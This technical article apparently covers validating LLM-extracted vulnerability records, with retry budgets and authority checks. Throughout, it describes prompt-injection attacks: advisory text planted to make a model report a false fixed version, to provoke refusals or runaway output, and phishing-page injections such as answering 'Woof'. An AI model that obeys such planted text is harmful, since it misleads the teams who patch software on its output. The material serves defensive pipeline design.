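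Newer studies mostly confirm that masks work where the engine supports the schema. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports a test on about 100 requests, each with its own schema. For every model tested, masks built from the schema beat masks that enforced only JSON syntax, which beat no masks. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) reports that structural failures disappeared but a "semantic gap" remained, meaning that a record with the right structure can still contain wrong values.

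Large schemas are harder. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, extract records from 35 PDF documents. They ran all 210 pairs of model and document twice, first with the schema in the prompt and then with each provider's structured output mode. The first run produced 107 valid records (51%) and the second produced 77 (37%).

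Most of that drop came from one schema. All three providers refused to compile a 31-field schema for résumés, although the models had produced 26 valid records when it was in the prompt. Some other results improved a lot. On research papers, for example, GPT-5.2 got 51.0% of fields right in structured output mode, up from 6.2%.

The acme-yaml schema has seven fields, three of which contain small version objects. At that size, a provider's structured output mode is the better choice if it supports all the keywords in the schema. If the provider rejects the schema and the team can't simplify it, putting the schema in the prompt still works, because the validator checks the output either way.

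### Does a fixed format make the answers worse?

In 2024 Tam and colleagues found that making models answer in JSON, XML or YAML weakened their reasoning. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) cites this result as a reason to measure whether values are correct as well as whether records are valid. One plausible explanation is that a model works problems out as it writes, so a format that asks for the answer straight away leaves no room for the working. Another is that masking can lead a model to write a wrong value. In a hypothetical example from Geng and colleagues, a model is about to write "89,000", but the format allows only digits. The mask blocks the comma, and the model may then write "890000".

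Kurt, a developer, replied the same year that the losses came from inadequate prompts, missing context and badly designed schemas. Geng and colleagues reran three of the disputed tasks on Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, using Kurt's prompts and a format that put a `reasoning` field before the `answer` field. On grade-school math problems, the model scored 80.1% without constraints and 81.6% to 83.8% with them, depending on the engine. Gains on the other two tasks were at most 3.3 percentage points, and no engine did worse than the unconstrained model on any task. These results are good evidence that constraints don't inevitably cause a large loss, though they come from one small model that could reason before answering.

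Results since then vary by model. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) compared plain JSON with structured output on four kinds of record. Averaged over all the models, first-attempt accuracy differed by at most about three percentage points on each kind, and structured output was more accurate on only one. But the accuracy of one model, Hermes 4 with 405 billion parameters, fell from 92.5% to 35.0% with structured output.

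In Ferguson and colleagues' test, GPT-5's score on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0% of fields. They suggest that keeping to the grammar may compete with attention to the document. A simpler possibility is that some records were invalid. An invalid record scores zero on all 13 fields, so two such records out of ten would more than account for the drop. Scores for the other three models that could read these documents changed by less than four points.

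*The Constraint Tax* (2026) attributes such results to the combination of model, prompt, decoding method, schema and validation code, so a score from one setup may not carry over to another. A team can test its own pipeline by running about a hundred advisories with known answers both ways and counting the correct fields.

Extraction needs some reasoning. If an advisory lists "all 2.x releases before 2.3.5" as affected, the model has to work out that the first affected version is 2.0.0 and the last is probably 2.3.4. Many current models can do this in a separate thinking phase before they answer. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Structured outputs*, the grammar applies to the final answer but not to the thinking. Anthropic also warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may make the model refuse. With such models, the acme-yaml schema is better without a `reasoning` field,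 which would also add more free text to keep away from the acting component.

### What providers support and return

Providers accept only part of JSON Schema. OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, the company's own guide, and Anthropic's differ on several keywords that matter for vulnerability records:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| `minimum`, `maximum` | supported | unsupported |
| `maxLength` | missing from the list of supported keywords | unsupported |
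| `maxItems` | supported | unsupported |
| Optional fields | none | up to 24 |
| Recursive schemas | supported | unsupported |
| Enum values | up to 1,000 per schema | no set number, but the compiled grammar has a size limit |
| Unsupported schema | error | error (HTTP 400) |
| Refusal | separate `refusal` value | `stop_reason` is "refusal" |
| Reply cut off at the length limit | `finish_reason` is "length", or `status` is "incomplete" in the newer interface | `stop_reason` is "max_tokens" |

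Google's API, in a passage that Ferguson and colleagues quote from its documentation, "may reject very large or deeply nested schemas."

Anthropic would reject the acme-yaml schema as written, because it limits version numbers with `minimum` and `maximum` and the summary with `maxLength`. OpenAI may reject it over `maxLength`. The solution is for the validator to use the full schema and the controller to send the provider a simplified copy. Some of Anthropic's programming libraries automate this by moving an unsupported limit into the field's description, where the model can read it. Those that also validate replies use the original schema to do so. Anthropic's Java library instead reports the unsupported keyword as an error.

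A long package list causes a similar problem. An inventory of 1,000 packages needs 1,001 enum values, including "not_listed", which exceeds OpenAI's limit for a whole schema. The simplified copy can make `package` a plain string and have the validator check it against the list. The model might then write "Acme YAML" and fail the check, but the validator still rejects every unlisted name.

Both guides say developers won't need to retry badly formatted replies, but both list exceptions. The model can refuse, or the reply can hit the length limit partway through a record. OpenAI's examples for its older JSON mode also check for a content filter that stops generation early. Anthropic adds that enum values may come back with different capitalization and no error. Anthropic's API returns refusals with the HTTP status 200, which normally means success, so a controller that checks only for HTTP errors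 would treat a refusal as an ordinary answer. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* describes a separate refusal value that lets code detect refusals. The controller should check for refusals and early stops before it reads the text, and treat anything except a normal finish as a failed attempt.

Both companies describe refusals in general terms, as a matter of safety. Vulnerability text often includes working exploit code, so it seems likely to trigger refusals, though this is an inference.

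Attackers can also provoke refusals. Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, planted text in imitation phishing pages to disrupt models that classify websites. Some of the text contained requests for violent or illegal content, meant to make the model or a safety filter refuse. Other text contained instructions to answer in YAML instead of JSON, or to produce endless output that would run into the length limit. Each type sometimes stopped the classifier from returning a usable answer.

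Constrained decoding prevents the switch to YAML but not a refusal. Someone who wants a flaw in acme-yaml to stay unpatched could therefore add text to the advisory that makes the model refuse to read it.

### The validator, stage by stage

Suppose the model finishes normally and returns this record:

```json
{
  "package": "acme-yaml",
  "affected_from": { "major": 2, "minor": 0, "patch": 0 },
  "affected_to": { "major": 2, "minor": 3, "patch": 4 },
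  "fixed_version": { "major": 2, "minor": 3, "patch": 5 },
  "severity": "high",
  "weakness": "CWE-502",
  "summary": "Loading a crafted configuration file can run code."
}
```

The validator runs five checks, and the record has to pass each one before the next begins. The checks that need the least computation come first, and each check makes the next one safer to run.

1. Size limit. The record above takes up just over 300 bytes. A limit of 8,192 bytes leaves room for a 600-character summary even if the model writes every character as a long escape code. A reply in which planted text has made the model copy out the advisory 500 times fails here, before the parser spends any time or memory on it.

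2. Strict parse. The parser turns the text into an object, and accepts exactly one JSON object with nothing before or after it. The record above passes. A version with a second `fixed_version` field at the end, giving 2.3.1, fails. RFC 8259, the JSON standard, says only that names within an object "SHOULD be unique". Some parsers reject a repeated name, while others silently keep the first or last copy. The schema check can't catch the repeat because it sees only the finished object, in which one copy has already disappeared. This stage would also catch a fault that users described on OpenAI's community forum in 2026, in which the model returned the same JSON twice in a row.

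3. Schema. The validator compares the object with the full schema, including the limits that the provider never received. The record passes. A record with "unsafe deserialization" as its `weakness` fails, because that phrase isn't one of the listed values.

4. Cross-field checks. The first affected version must not be higher than the last, and the fix must be higher than both. 2.3.5 passes, and the planted 2.3.1 fails. If the schema allows several affected ranges, each range needs its own fixed version, since maintainers often fix an old series and a new one separately.

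5. Reference checks. The validator compares fields with a trusted outside source. It might ask the package registry whether acme-yaml 2.3.5 exists. Suppose the planted sentence had asked for 2.3.6, which nobody has released. That number is above every affected version and passes the first four stages, but the registry doesn't list it. A real but wrong version is harder to catch.

Reference checks come last partly because they are slow and partly for security. The validator has to put the package name and version into a request to another server. By this stage, the name comes from the team's own list and the version is three small integers, so nothing the attacker wrote can end up in the web address.

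In Python, the whole sequence is short. The last three functions stand for the team's own checks, and each raises an error if the record fails:

```python
import json

MAX_BYTES = 8192

def no_repeats(pairs):
    keys = [key for key, value in pairs]
    if len(keys) != len(set(keys)):
        raise ValueError("repeated key")
    return dict(pairs)

def no_constants(name):
    raise ValueError("not valid JSON: " + name)

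def validate(reply):
    if len(reply) > MAX_BYTES:
        raise ValueError("reply too long")
    record = json.loads(
        reply.decode("utf-8"),
        object_pairs_hook=no_repeats,
        parse_constant=no_constants,
    )
    check_schema(record)
    check_versions(record)
    check_registry(record)
    return record
```

The two helper functions are needed because Python's standard JSON parser, by default, keeps the last copy of a repeated key and accepts `NaN` and `Infinity`, which aren't valid JSON.

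The controller should treat every error from `validate` as a rejection, including unexpected ones. If the registry is down, the last check can't run, so the controller rejects the record. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) applies the same rule to an agent that writes a full plan before it acts. The plan goes through a series of checks, and if any step fails, the system drops the request.

### Which repairs are safe?

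Models that get the schema in the prompt often return a good record with a small formatting error, such as a Markdown code fence (a line of backticks above and below the record). In Ferguson and colleagues' prompt-only runs, 31 of the 103 failures came from a comma before a closing brace, which JSON forbids. Rejecting such records seems wasteful, and many teams repair them in code.

A repair is safe if it can't change any value and has only one possible result. Removing spaces around the record is safe, and so is removing a code fence if the reply has exactly one and nothing stands outside it. The controller can also correct the capitalization of an enum value if it matches just one listed option, and should then store the schema's spelling. Removing a trailing comma is safe only with code that can tell a comma between fields from one inside the summary text, which a simple search-and-replace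 can't do. The repaired record then goes through the same checks as any other.

Searching a longer reply for something that looks like a record is unsafe because planted text could get the model to quote a second record before or after its own, and the search could return the wrong one. Adding missing braces to a reply that hit the length limit is also unsafe, because a patch number of 12 could become 1 if the reply stopped between the digits.

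Filling in missing values is the most tempting repair and the most dangerous. If the controller fills in "low" whenever `severity` is missing, an attacker can make a serious flaw look minor by getting the model to leave the field out. Filling in the newest release as a missing fixed version is also a guess, because that release may still contain the flaw. Even "not_stated" would be a guess, because the advisory may state the value.

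The controller should also reject a record that contains "unsafe deserialization" where CWE-502 is required, and leave the correction to another attempt. Converting the phrase in code would give the right answer here, but code that maps loose phrases to categories gives an attacker more ways to get a record into each category.

Some validation libraries convert invalid values by default. Pydantic, which many Python programs use, converts the string "5" to the number 5 unless the developer turns on strict mode. That conversion is harmless, but the validator should reject any value that doesn't match the schema.

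Koide and colleagues published a defense that draws a similar line. Their system, InjectDefuser, surrounds a model that classifies websites as phishing or legitimate. It does three things:

- It tells the model to treat the page as untrusted data.
- It can supply a list of each brand's real web addresses.
- It checks the model's answer against a schema.

InjectDefuser automatically repairs minor formatting errors but treats major violations, such as a missing field or a wrong type, as possible signs that somebody has manipulated the output. For example, one planted text told the model to answer as a police dog, with the string "Woof" in place of the value `true`. A wrong type in a true-or-false field is a good reason to suspect the page, even though a repair tool might try to interpret the string.

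On 2,000 test pages, InjectDefuser cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 0.3% with GPT-5, but only from 84.7% to 61.7% with Llama 4 Maverick. These figures are for all three parts together, so we can learn little from them about validation alone. Koide and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the system failed to return "phishing", even if it returned nothing usable. Rejecting a malformed answer therefore can't lower the measured attack success rate, although it does stop the answer from reaching other software.

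### Passing on the object that was checked

After the last check, the controller has both the text the model wrote and the object the parser made from it. It should pass only the object to the acting component. If the acting component received the text, it would have to parse it again, perhaps with a different library in a different programming language. The two parsers might disagree about a repeated field or a very large number, and the acting component would then use a record that the controller had not checked. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) recommends the same rule for the commands that AI agents send to their tools: parse once, keep only the fields in the approved schema, and pass on that object.

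For this reason, `validate` returns `record`, not `reply`. For acme-yaml, the controller builds a new object from `record`, copying the six typed fields by name and replacing the summary with a handle. If the acting component runs on another machine, the controller writes fresh JSON from the new object, which can't contain repeated fields or stray text because the controller's own code wrote it.

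## How many retries should be allowed?

Three attempts per record is a sensible limit for most pipelines, though some failures warrant fewer. A second or third attempt recovers many legitimate records that failed because of a formatting error. It also increases the chance that planted text will produce a malicious record that passes validation, so the controller should check why an attempt failed before retrying.

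Most libraries count only the retries after the first attempt, so a developer would usually set a budget of three as `max_retries=2`.

### Which failures deserve another attempt?

The controller can tell four causes apart by where the failure occurs:

- Network error. No reply arrives, or the provider returns an HTTP error such as 429 (too many requests) or 503 (service unavailable). The controller can safely wait and send the same request again. It shouldn't repeat a request that failed because of a bad API key or an unsupported schema, since that will fail every time.
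- Malformed output. The reply isn't one complete JSON object. Models often get this right when asked again, so it deserves a retry.
- Schema violation. The JSON parses, but a field breaks a rule. This deserves a retry too, especially if the controller can tell the model which rule it broke.
- Refusal. The same model will probably refuse the same text again, so a retry mostly wastes money. Rewording the prompt until the model gives in is worse, because it means working around a safety measure on text that a stranger wrote. The item should go to a person. If a team prefers to try a second model, that call should count toward the same budget, and the team should trust the second model as much as the first.

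A timeout is harder to classify because the network may be slow, or planted text may have made the model generate endless output. Capping output tokens slightly above what a normal record needs, including any thinking, stops the model before the timeout. The controller then receives a reply that hit the length limit and counts it as a failed attempt.

One retry is enough when a record fails a cross-field or reference check. If a fixed version is lower than an affected one, for example, the cause is rarely a formatting mistake. Either the advisory is confusing or somebody has tampered with it. If the package registry is down, the controller should repeat the lookup without calling the model again, because a new record wouldn't help.

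### What the libraries do by default

Instructor and Pydantic AI are Python libraries that request a record from a model, validate it and ask again if it fails. Their defaults, according to Instructor's *Retry Logic with Tenacity*, a table of options elsewhere in Instructor's documentation, and Pydantic's *Retries*, are low:

| | Instructor | Pydantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Retries after failed validation | 0 | 1 |
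| Network retries | left to the provider's client library, which makes 2 for OpenAI and Anthropic | left to the provider's client library, which makes 2 for most providers, 4 for AWS Bedrock and none for Google |
| When retries run out | raises an exception | raises an exception |
| Token limit | optional, checked between attempts | optional |
| Limit on model responses | none beyond the retry setting | 50 per run |

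The number of requests actually sent can be much higher, because several layers of software retry independently and their attempts multiply. Pydantic gives an example with two validation retries, two retries in OpenAI's client library, and a network layer that sends each request up to twice. One record can then cause 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 requests. At ten seconds each, they take three minutes, not counting waits between retries. Temporal, a workflow engine that can run such pipelines, retries a failed model request without limit unless the developer sets a maximum.

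The product is only an upper bound on the number of HTTP requests. Instructor describes a call that hits a rate limit, then gets invalid JSON, then hits a server error, and finally succeeds. That call takes four HTTP requests but only two attempts at the record. Instructor also warns that `max_retries` names two different settings, one for the network and one for validation, so a developer can easily change the wrong one.

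Pydantic advises letting one layer handle network retries and giving every other layer a single attempt. Instructor suggests five attempts for rate limits, four for network errors and two or three for validation errors, but offers no measurements to support those numbers.

If the result type allows `None`, Pydantic AI accepts an empty reply as valid instead of retrying. To help extraction fail closed, the type for an acme-yaml record should therefore not allow `None`.

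### What retries fixed in 3,997 attempts

The best measurements come from Verma's *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, which ran nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026. In each run, the model named the people and things in a question, collected facts about them, and answered it. Each of these three steps had to return a JSON record that fitted a schema stated in the prompt. If a record failed, the program sent the model the error message and asked again, up to a maximum of four attempts.

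The questions came from HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and FinanceBench, a set about company finances. None of the text was hostile or about vulnerabilities, and Verma didn't check whether the answers were right.

Of 2,896 first attempts, 2,192 (75.7%) were valid. Retries fixed 679 of the other 704, and 948 of the 973 runs completed all three steps. The 1,126 failed attempts fell into seven categories:

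| Failure | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| JSON inside a Markdown code fence | 681 | 60.5% |
| Text or list over its length limit | 263 | 23.4% |
| Identifier that didn't match its pattern | 126 | 11.2% |
| The schema itself returned in place of a record | 38 | 3.4% |
| Prose before the JSON | 9 | 0.8% |
| Value missing from a fixed list | 8 | 0.7% |
| Other unparseable reply | 1 | 0.1% |

The last row was an empty reply from Claude Sonnet 5 that used all 4,096 allowed output tokens. It probably hit the length limit, but the program didn't log why the model stopped.

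Claude Haiku 4.5 caused 878 of the failures. For the other eight models, 90.5% of first attempts were valid, and one retry was nearly always enough. They failed 229 first attempts and needed 247 retries in total, so the second attempt succeeded at least 212 times.

Those eight models eventually got every record right except one, from GPT-4o mini. The model broke a rule about identifiers that wasn't in the prompt, and kept breaking it even though each error message included the required pattern. The prompt should include every rule that the validator enforces on the model's output.

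Many of the error messages were also incomplete. A parser stops at a code fence and reports only that the text isn't valid JSON. When Verma removed the fences from the 681 fenced replies, 354 still violated the schema, nearly always because some text was too long. So 354 of the 1,101 retry messages (32.2%) mentioned only the invalid JSON and omitted the schema violation that would make the next attempt fail as well.

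### One model, attempt by attempt

Haiku attempted 475 records and made 1,329 attempts, and 24 records were never valid. From these totals and the results of the first two attempts, the other two rows follow:

| Attempt | Records tried | Valid | Success rate | Still unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 475 | 0 | 0% | 475 |
| 2 | 475 | 240 | 50.5% | 235 |
| 3 | 235 | 91 | 38.7% | 144 |
| 4 | 144 | 120 | 83.3% | 24 |

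Haiku's average failure rate was 66.1%. If every attempt had failed at that rate, 161 records would have been valid the first time, and about 90 (475 × 0.661⁴) would have exhausted the budget. Actually, none were valid the first time, and 24 exhausted the budget. A single rate can't describe this loop because the attempts differed. Every first reply came in a code fence, and so did 165 of the second replies. Once the fences were gone, violations of the length limits showed up, and they caused every failure from the third attempt onward.

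All 144 fourth attempts therefore followed a message about a length limit, and 120 of them succeeded. This is consistent with specific messages helping, but Verma never ran retries without feedback, so an extra attempt without a message might have done as well. In all 24 records that exhausted their retries, the same field was too long on every attempt, and in 23 of them the model had received only one message about it.

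A limit of two attempts would have lost 211 of the 451 records that Haiku eventually got right, and a limit of three would have lost 120. These figures overstate the need for four or more attempts, because much of Haiku's fourth attempt made up for a parser that was too strict and messages that left out the real fault. If the program had removed the fences, 261 of the 475 first replies would have been valid, more than the second attempt achieved.

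Studies of code repair also suggest that the benefit of further retries falls quickly. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) tested three low-cost models with up to ten repairs on tasks such as translating code and writing tests. In one translation tool, the first repair raised the number of completed tasks by 31.7% on average and the second by 1.5%. A simple loop that wrote tests improved for longer, with gains of 266.7%, 92.2%, 11.5% and 12.7% over the first four repairs. Across all the tools, most of the gain came from the first three or four repairs.

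Kiecker and colleagues also ran two versions of one code-writing tool. The first repair added 4.6% when the first prompt contained the tests that the code had to pass, and 871.4% when it didn't, because most initial attempts without the tests had failed. A complete first prompt can save an attempt, which is another reason to state every rule at the start.

### What retries give an attacker

Suppose planted text gives each attempt a probability q of producing a malicious record that passes every check, and a probability f of producing an invalid record. Otherwise the record is valid and honest. The loop stops at the first valid record, so it accepts a malicious one on attempt i only if the previous i − 1 attempts were all invalid. The probability of that is f^(i−1) × q. Adding up the terms for a budget of k attempts gives:

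P = q(1 + f + f² + … + f^(k−1)) = q(1 − f^k) / (1 − f)

With q at 2%, the chance of accepting a malicious record depends heavily on how often the other attempts fail:

| Budget | f = 5% | f = 50% | f = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 attempts | 2.1% | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| 3 attempts | 2.1% | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| 4 attempts | 2.1% | 3.75% | 6.9% |
| 10 attempts | 2.1% | 4.0% | 13.0% |

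If honest output nearly always passes validation, retries hardly help the attacker, because the loop usually stops at an honest record. The attacker therefore benefits from text that makes honest output fail, such as a request for a very long summary. If the attacker's chance of success on a single attempt is q, the chance over k attempts is at most k times q, so a budget of three attempts at most triples it.

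The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real ones aren't. At temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's choices as repeatable as possible, an identical prompt tends to give the same answer, so a plain retry does little to help either honest or malicious output pass. Teams can't always choose this setting, since five of the nine models in Verma's study reject any explicit temperature. Feedback also changes the odds, sometimes in the attacker's favor.

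Repeated failure is also evidence that the text is hostile. Suppose one advisory in 1,000 is hostile, and that attempts fail 90% of the time on hostile text and 5% of the time on harmless text. About a quarter of the advisories that fail twice would then be hostile (0.001 × 0.81 against 0.999 × 0.0025). This estimate is too high because failures on harmless text tend to repeat, as they did with Haiku, which failed twice on half of its harmless records. But if a model rarely fails, a record that passes only on the third attempt deserves less trust. The controller should store the attempt number with the record so that the rules on autonomy can use it.

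A budget per record also does not limit resubmission. With f at 50% and a budget of three, an attacker who submits 20 separate reports has a 51% chance of getting at least one malicious record through. With a single attempt per report, the chance is still 33%. The controller should therefore treat a new revision of an advisory as the same item and limit how many items it processes from one source in a day.

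### What the retry message should contain

A retry message that explains the error can help a malicious record pass validation. Suppose the cross-field check has rejected 2.3.1 as the fix for acme-yaml, and the controller tells the model that the fixed version must be higher than the last affected one. If the model still follows the planted sentence, it might satisfy this rule by changing the affected range to end at 2.3.0. Version 2.3.1 exists, so the record also passes the registry check and is accepted.

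SPA, Girrens and Wang's plan-first agent system, calls its planner only once per request and never sends validation failures back to it, so nobody can revise an unsafe plan repeatedly until it passes. An extraction pipeline doesn't need to be that strict, because an error message about a missing brace contains nothing useful for an attack.

For such errors, a list of the permitted answers seems to help most. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, had two small models write short plans for 50 text-adventure games, with four calls per game. When a plan contained an impossible command, the program sent one of four messages:

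| Message after a failed plan | Games solved, 14-billion-parameter model | Games solved, 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| The original error | 14 | 8 |
| Position of the error and the rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| Position, rejected command and permitted commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same information as a JSON record | 36 | 29 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the list of permitted commands. In a smaller test on 15 games, raising the limit from four calls to eight while giving the models only the original error solved no more games. Extraction will probably gain less from such a list, because the schema already includes the five options for `severity`, whereas the permitted commands were new information for the models.

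The second row matters for security because the rejected value is the part of an error message that an attacker can write, and repeating it to the model hardly helped. Ray and Goyal didn't test a message that gave the permitted answers without the rejected value, but there is little reason to expect it to do worse.

The controller should therefore write retry messages using only the schema and fixed sentences. If `weakness` contains "unsafe deserialization", the controller gives the field's name and its eight permitted values. If the model has added a field, the controller reports an unexpected field without naming it, since the model may have copied the name from the advisory. Each message should cover every violation, so the controller must remove any code fence and then validate the record, as Verma proposes but didn't test.

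When a version check fails, the message to the model should be a fixed sentence such as "Read the version numbers in the advisory again." This prompts the model to reread the advisory without revealing which rule its answer has to satisfy.

### Where error messages must not go

Validation libraries usually include the rejected value in their error messages. Pydantic warns that this feedback may contain untrusted user input, and wraps it in tags before sending it to the model. This precaution is reasonable for the quarantined model, which has already received the whole advisory.

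Sending the same message to the acting component would be a serious mistake. Suppose the model writes a paragraph of instructions in the `severity` field. The schema rejects the record, but the error message contains the paragraph. If the controller forwards the error for the acting component to handle, it delivers the text that the schema was meant to stop.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues constrain the quarantined model's output so that it cannot form a feedback loop with the privileged model. An error message that quotes this output needs the same constraints. Attacks may even work better through error messages than through ordinary data. In a small test on four models, Patel and Pai (*VATS*, 2026) found that models obeyed planted instructions more often when the instructions arrived in an error message. They recommend keeping error codes separate from explanatory text.

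In most pipelines, the acting component doesn't need information about failed items. If it does, the controller should send one code from a short fixed list, such as "schema" or "refusal". Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that even the fact that an error occurred carries one bit. Their concern is secrets leaking out through errors, but the same count applies to an attacker's influence coming in. A code from a list of seven carries about 2.8 bits.

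The detail shouldn't go back to the person who submitted the text either. Some bug-report forms send automatic replies, and a reply that identifies the failed check would let an attacker adjust the report until it passed. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) presents a formal model of agent security that treats an attacker who can see refused requests, through an error message or a log, separately from one who sees only the agent's permitted actions. A defense that works against one may fail against the other. An automatic reply should only confirm that the report has arrived.

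### A budget for each cause

These limits for the acme-yaml pipeline follow from the evidence above. They are a starting point, because nobody has tested retry budgets on hostile vulnerability text.

| Cause | What the controller may do next | Message to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Network error or rate limit | Send the same request up to four times in total, outside the budget | None |
| Malformed output | Up to two more attempts | "Return one JSON object and nothing else." |
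| Schema violation | Up to two more attempts | Field, rule and permitted values |
| Reply cut off at the length limit | One more attempt | None |
| Versions inconsistent or missing from the registry | One more attempt | "Read the version numbers in the advisory again." |
| Registry unavailable | Repeat the lookup up to three times, then stop | None |
| Refusal | Stop | None |

Each record gets at most three attempts, whatever mixture of failures occurs. Three should be enough because eight of Verma's nine models rarely needed even that many, and the main reasons Haiku needed a fourth are avoidable. A team should reduce the limit to two if its logs show that third attempts hardly ever produce a valid record, which seems likely wherever a provider's structured output mode works well.

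In Python, the loop can look like this:

```python
EXTRA = {
    "malformed": 2,
    "schema": 2,
    "cut_off": 1,
    "versions": 1,
    "not_in_registry": 1,
}

def extract(advisory):
    attempt, limit, note = 0, 3, None
    while attempt < limit:
        attempt += 1
        reply = ask_model(advisory, note)
        if reply.finished:
            try:
                return validate(reply.body), "ok", attempt
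            except Exception as error:
                code, note = explain(error)
        else:
            code, note = reply.stop_code, None
        limit = min(limit, attempt + EXTRA.get(code, 0))
    return None, code, attempt
```

The `explain` function turns an error into a code and a message made only of fixed text and parts of the schema. Errors with any code that isn't in `EXTRA`, including "refusal" and unforeseen codes, get no retries. Each call to `ask_model` starts afresh with the advisory and the message, without the rejected reply. This keeps the prompt short, but Verma's loop and Ray and Goyal's both included the rejected reply, and nobody has compared the two methods on this task.

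The function returns a failure as an ordinary value, so the calling code has to check the result before it can use a record. Exceptions are easier to mishandle. *LACUNA* (2026) describes a system that offers both methods and uses a compiler to check model-written code. It notes that code meant to catch one call's failure can also catch failures from calls nested inside it. In a patching pipeline, such a broad exception handler might log the error and continue with an old record.

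The total time should have a separate limit. Three attempts, each sent up to four times with a 30-second timeout, could take six minutes plus the waits between them. A five-minute deadline for the whole item is generous for an advisory, and the controller has to enforce it itself. Instructor's timeout, for example, doesn't interrupt a request in progress. Even if the controller cancels a request, the provider may still finish it and charge for it.

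An item that has met only network errors can go back in the queue with its retry count unchanged, because the errors had nothing to do with its text. It can't trigger any action while it waits. After an hour, it should be treated as having exhausted its retries, so that people who could read an urgent advisory themselves still see it during a long outage.

Limits on token use work best when the controller sets them before the first call. Every retry sends the advisory again, so limiting the advisory's length also limits the tokens used by retries. With a limit of 20,000 input tokens per advisory, three attempts can use at most about 60,000, plus the prompt and the short replies. The token budgets in these libraries are less strict. Instructor checks its budget only after a failed attempt, so the last request can exceed it.

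The final limit applies to the whole pipeline. A team that reads every new CVE entry would have processed a little over 300 a day in 2026, so even three attempts at each would take fewer than 1,000 calls a day. But an overnight model update or one bad schema edit can make every item fail, use all its retries and need human review. The controller should track the share of first attempts that fail. If that share rises far above normal, for example from 5% to 30% over the last 100 items, the controller should pause the queue and alert a person.

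## What can a valid record still get wrong?

A record can fit the schema and still give the wrong version, or contain a value from someone who had no right to supply it. Form, truth and authority are separate properties. A record has the right form if it fits the schema, and it is true if its values match the facts about the software. A value has authority if whoever supplied it is entitled to set that field.

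A value can come from an authoritative source and still be false, for example when acme-yaml's maintainers mistype a version number in their own advisory. A stranger's bug report might correctly name 2.3.5 as the fix, but the stranger has no authority over what a company installs.

The planted version number, 2.3.1, has the right form but is false. If the record also ends the affected range at 2.3.0, it passes both the cross-field check and the package registry lookup. An accurate advisory about a different flaw could produce the same record, so no rule based only on the record can reject it. Only a reference check against a source that lists which versions contain this flaw can catch it.

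### Who may set each field?

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, tested whether a schema protects authority over an agent's actions. In the 192 test cases, agents read text an attacker can write, such as bug reports and build logs, and then propose an action. Some fields of each action, such as the tool, the target and the approval status, are protected because they determine what the action is, where it is directed or whether it is approved.

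| | Untrusted text filled protected fields | Malicious destination used | Legitimate actions allowed | Unauthorized execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Schema only | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Authority check on each field | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The schema stopped the malicious destinations, presumably because they weren't permitted values. It did nothing about where the permitted values came from.

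The 100% in the last column is less serious than it sounds, because an execution counts as unauthorized whenever untrusted text set a protected field without permission, even if the action was harmless. Every rate is exactly 0% or 100%, which suggests that the results follow from the rules of each design and would be much the same with any model. The results are good evidence that a schema doesn't check authority, but they don't measure how often a real pipeline would do damage. In a smaller sandbox test, the schema alone let through all six unsafe actions, while the full system blocked all six and allowed six harmless ones.

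Santos-Grueiro tracks who influenced a choice as well as who wrote the characters. This matters for enums such as `package` in the acme-yaml schema, where the team wrote the options but the advisory determines which one the model picks. The choice is therefore as untrusted as the rest of the record.

### Typed releases

If untrusted text could never influence a protected field, a patching system couldn't use advisories at all. Santos-Grueiro's solution is the typed release, which is permission for one checked value to fill one particular field. It works like this:

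1. The model proposes a value, which remains untrusted.
2. Trusted code puts the value into a standard form and checks it against trusted data, such as the current list of files in a repository.
3. If the value passes, the code issues a release that states its type, its source and the one field it may fill.
4. Just before the action runs, a gate confirms that every protected field has either a trusted source or a release for that exact field.

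A file path from a build log can fill the file-path field, but nothing in the log can determine which tool is used or mark the action as approved.

An upgrade request for acme-yaml might have four fields: the action, the package, the version and the approval. The team's policy sets the action, and its approval system sets the approval. Only the package and the version come from the record, and each has its own release into the request. If the advisory claims that the security team has already approved the upgrade, the claim has no effect because no release exists for the approval field.

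The team also has to decide whose text can lead to a release. A reasonable rule is to accept the fixed version only from advisories in the repository that the package registry lists for acme-yaml. The fake SQLite advisories of July 2026 would have failed this test because they came from a newly created repository instead of SQLite's own. A public bug report could still lead to a ticket, but not to an upgrade.

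This rule doesn't catch a sentence that somebody has managed to add to the maintainers' own advisory. The sentence comes from the right source, so the code would issue a release for 2.3.1 if it checked only that the version exists. Santos-Grueiro's guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the checks in step 2 are good enough and leaves the quality of the result to other tests.

The policies are also easy to get wrong. An audit of the project's own policies for 24 kinds of action initially found 18 problems, half of them high-severity. The problems included releases with no stated destination and an approval field that accepted ordinary language.

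### Planted text that picks a permitted answer

A typed release limits which fields untrusted text can reach, but the text can still change the values in those fields. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) measured how often this happens with security logs. Attackers write parts of these logs, because the logs record the web addresses they request and the usernames they try.

Pandey and Bhujang had GPT-4o mini label log entries, summarize them or recommend a response. They combined these three tasks with four kinds of attack and four levels of defense, for 48 conditions. Each condition had 120 malicious entries, all with planted text, and 80 harmless ones.

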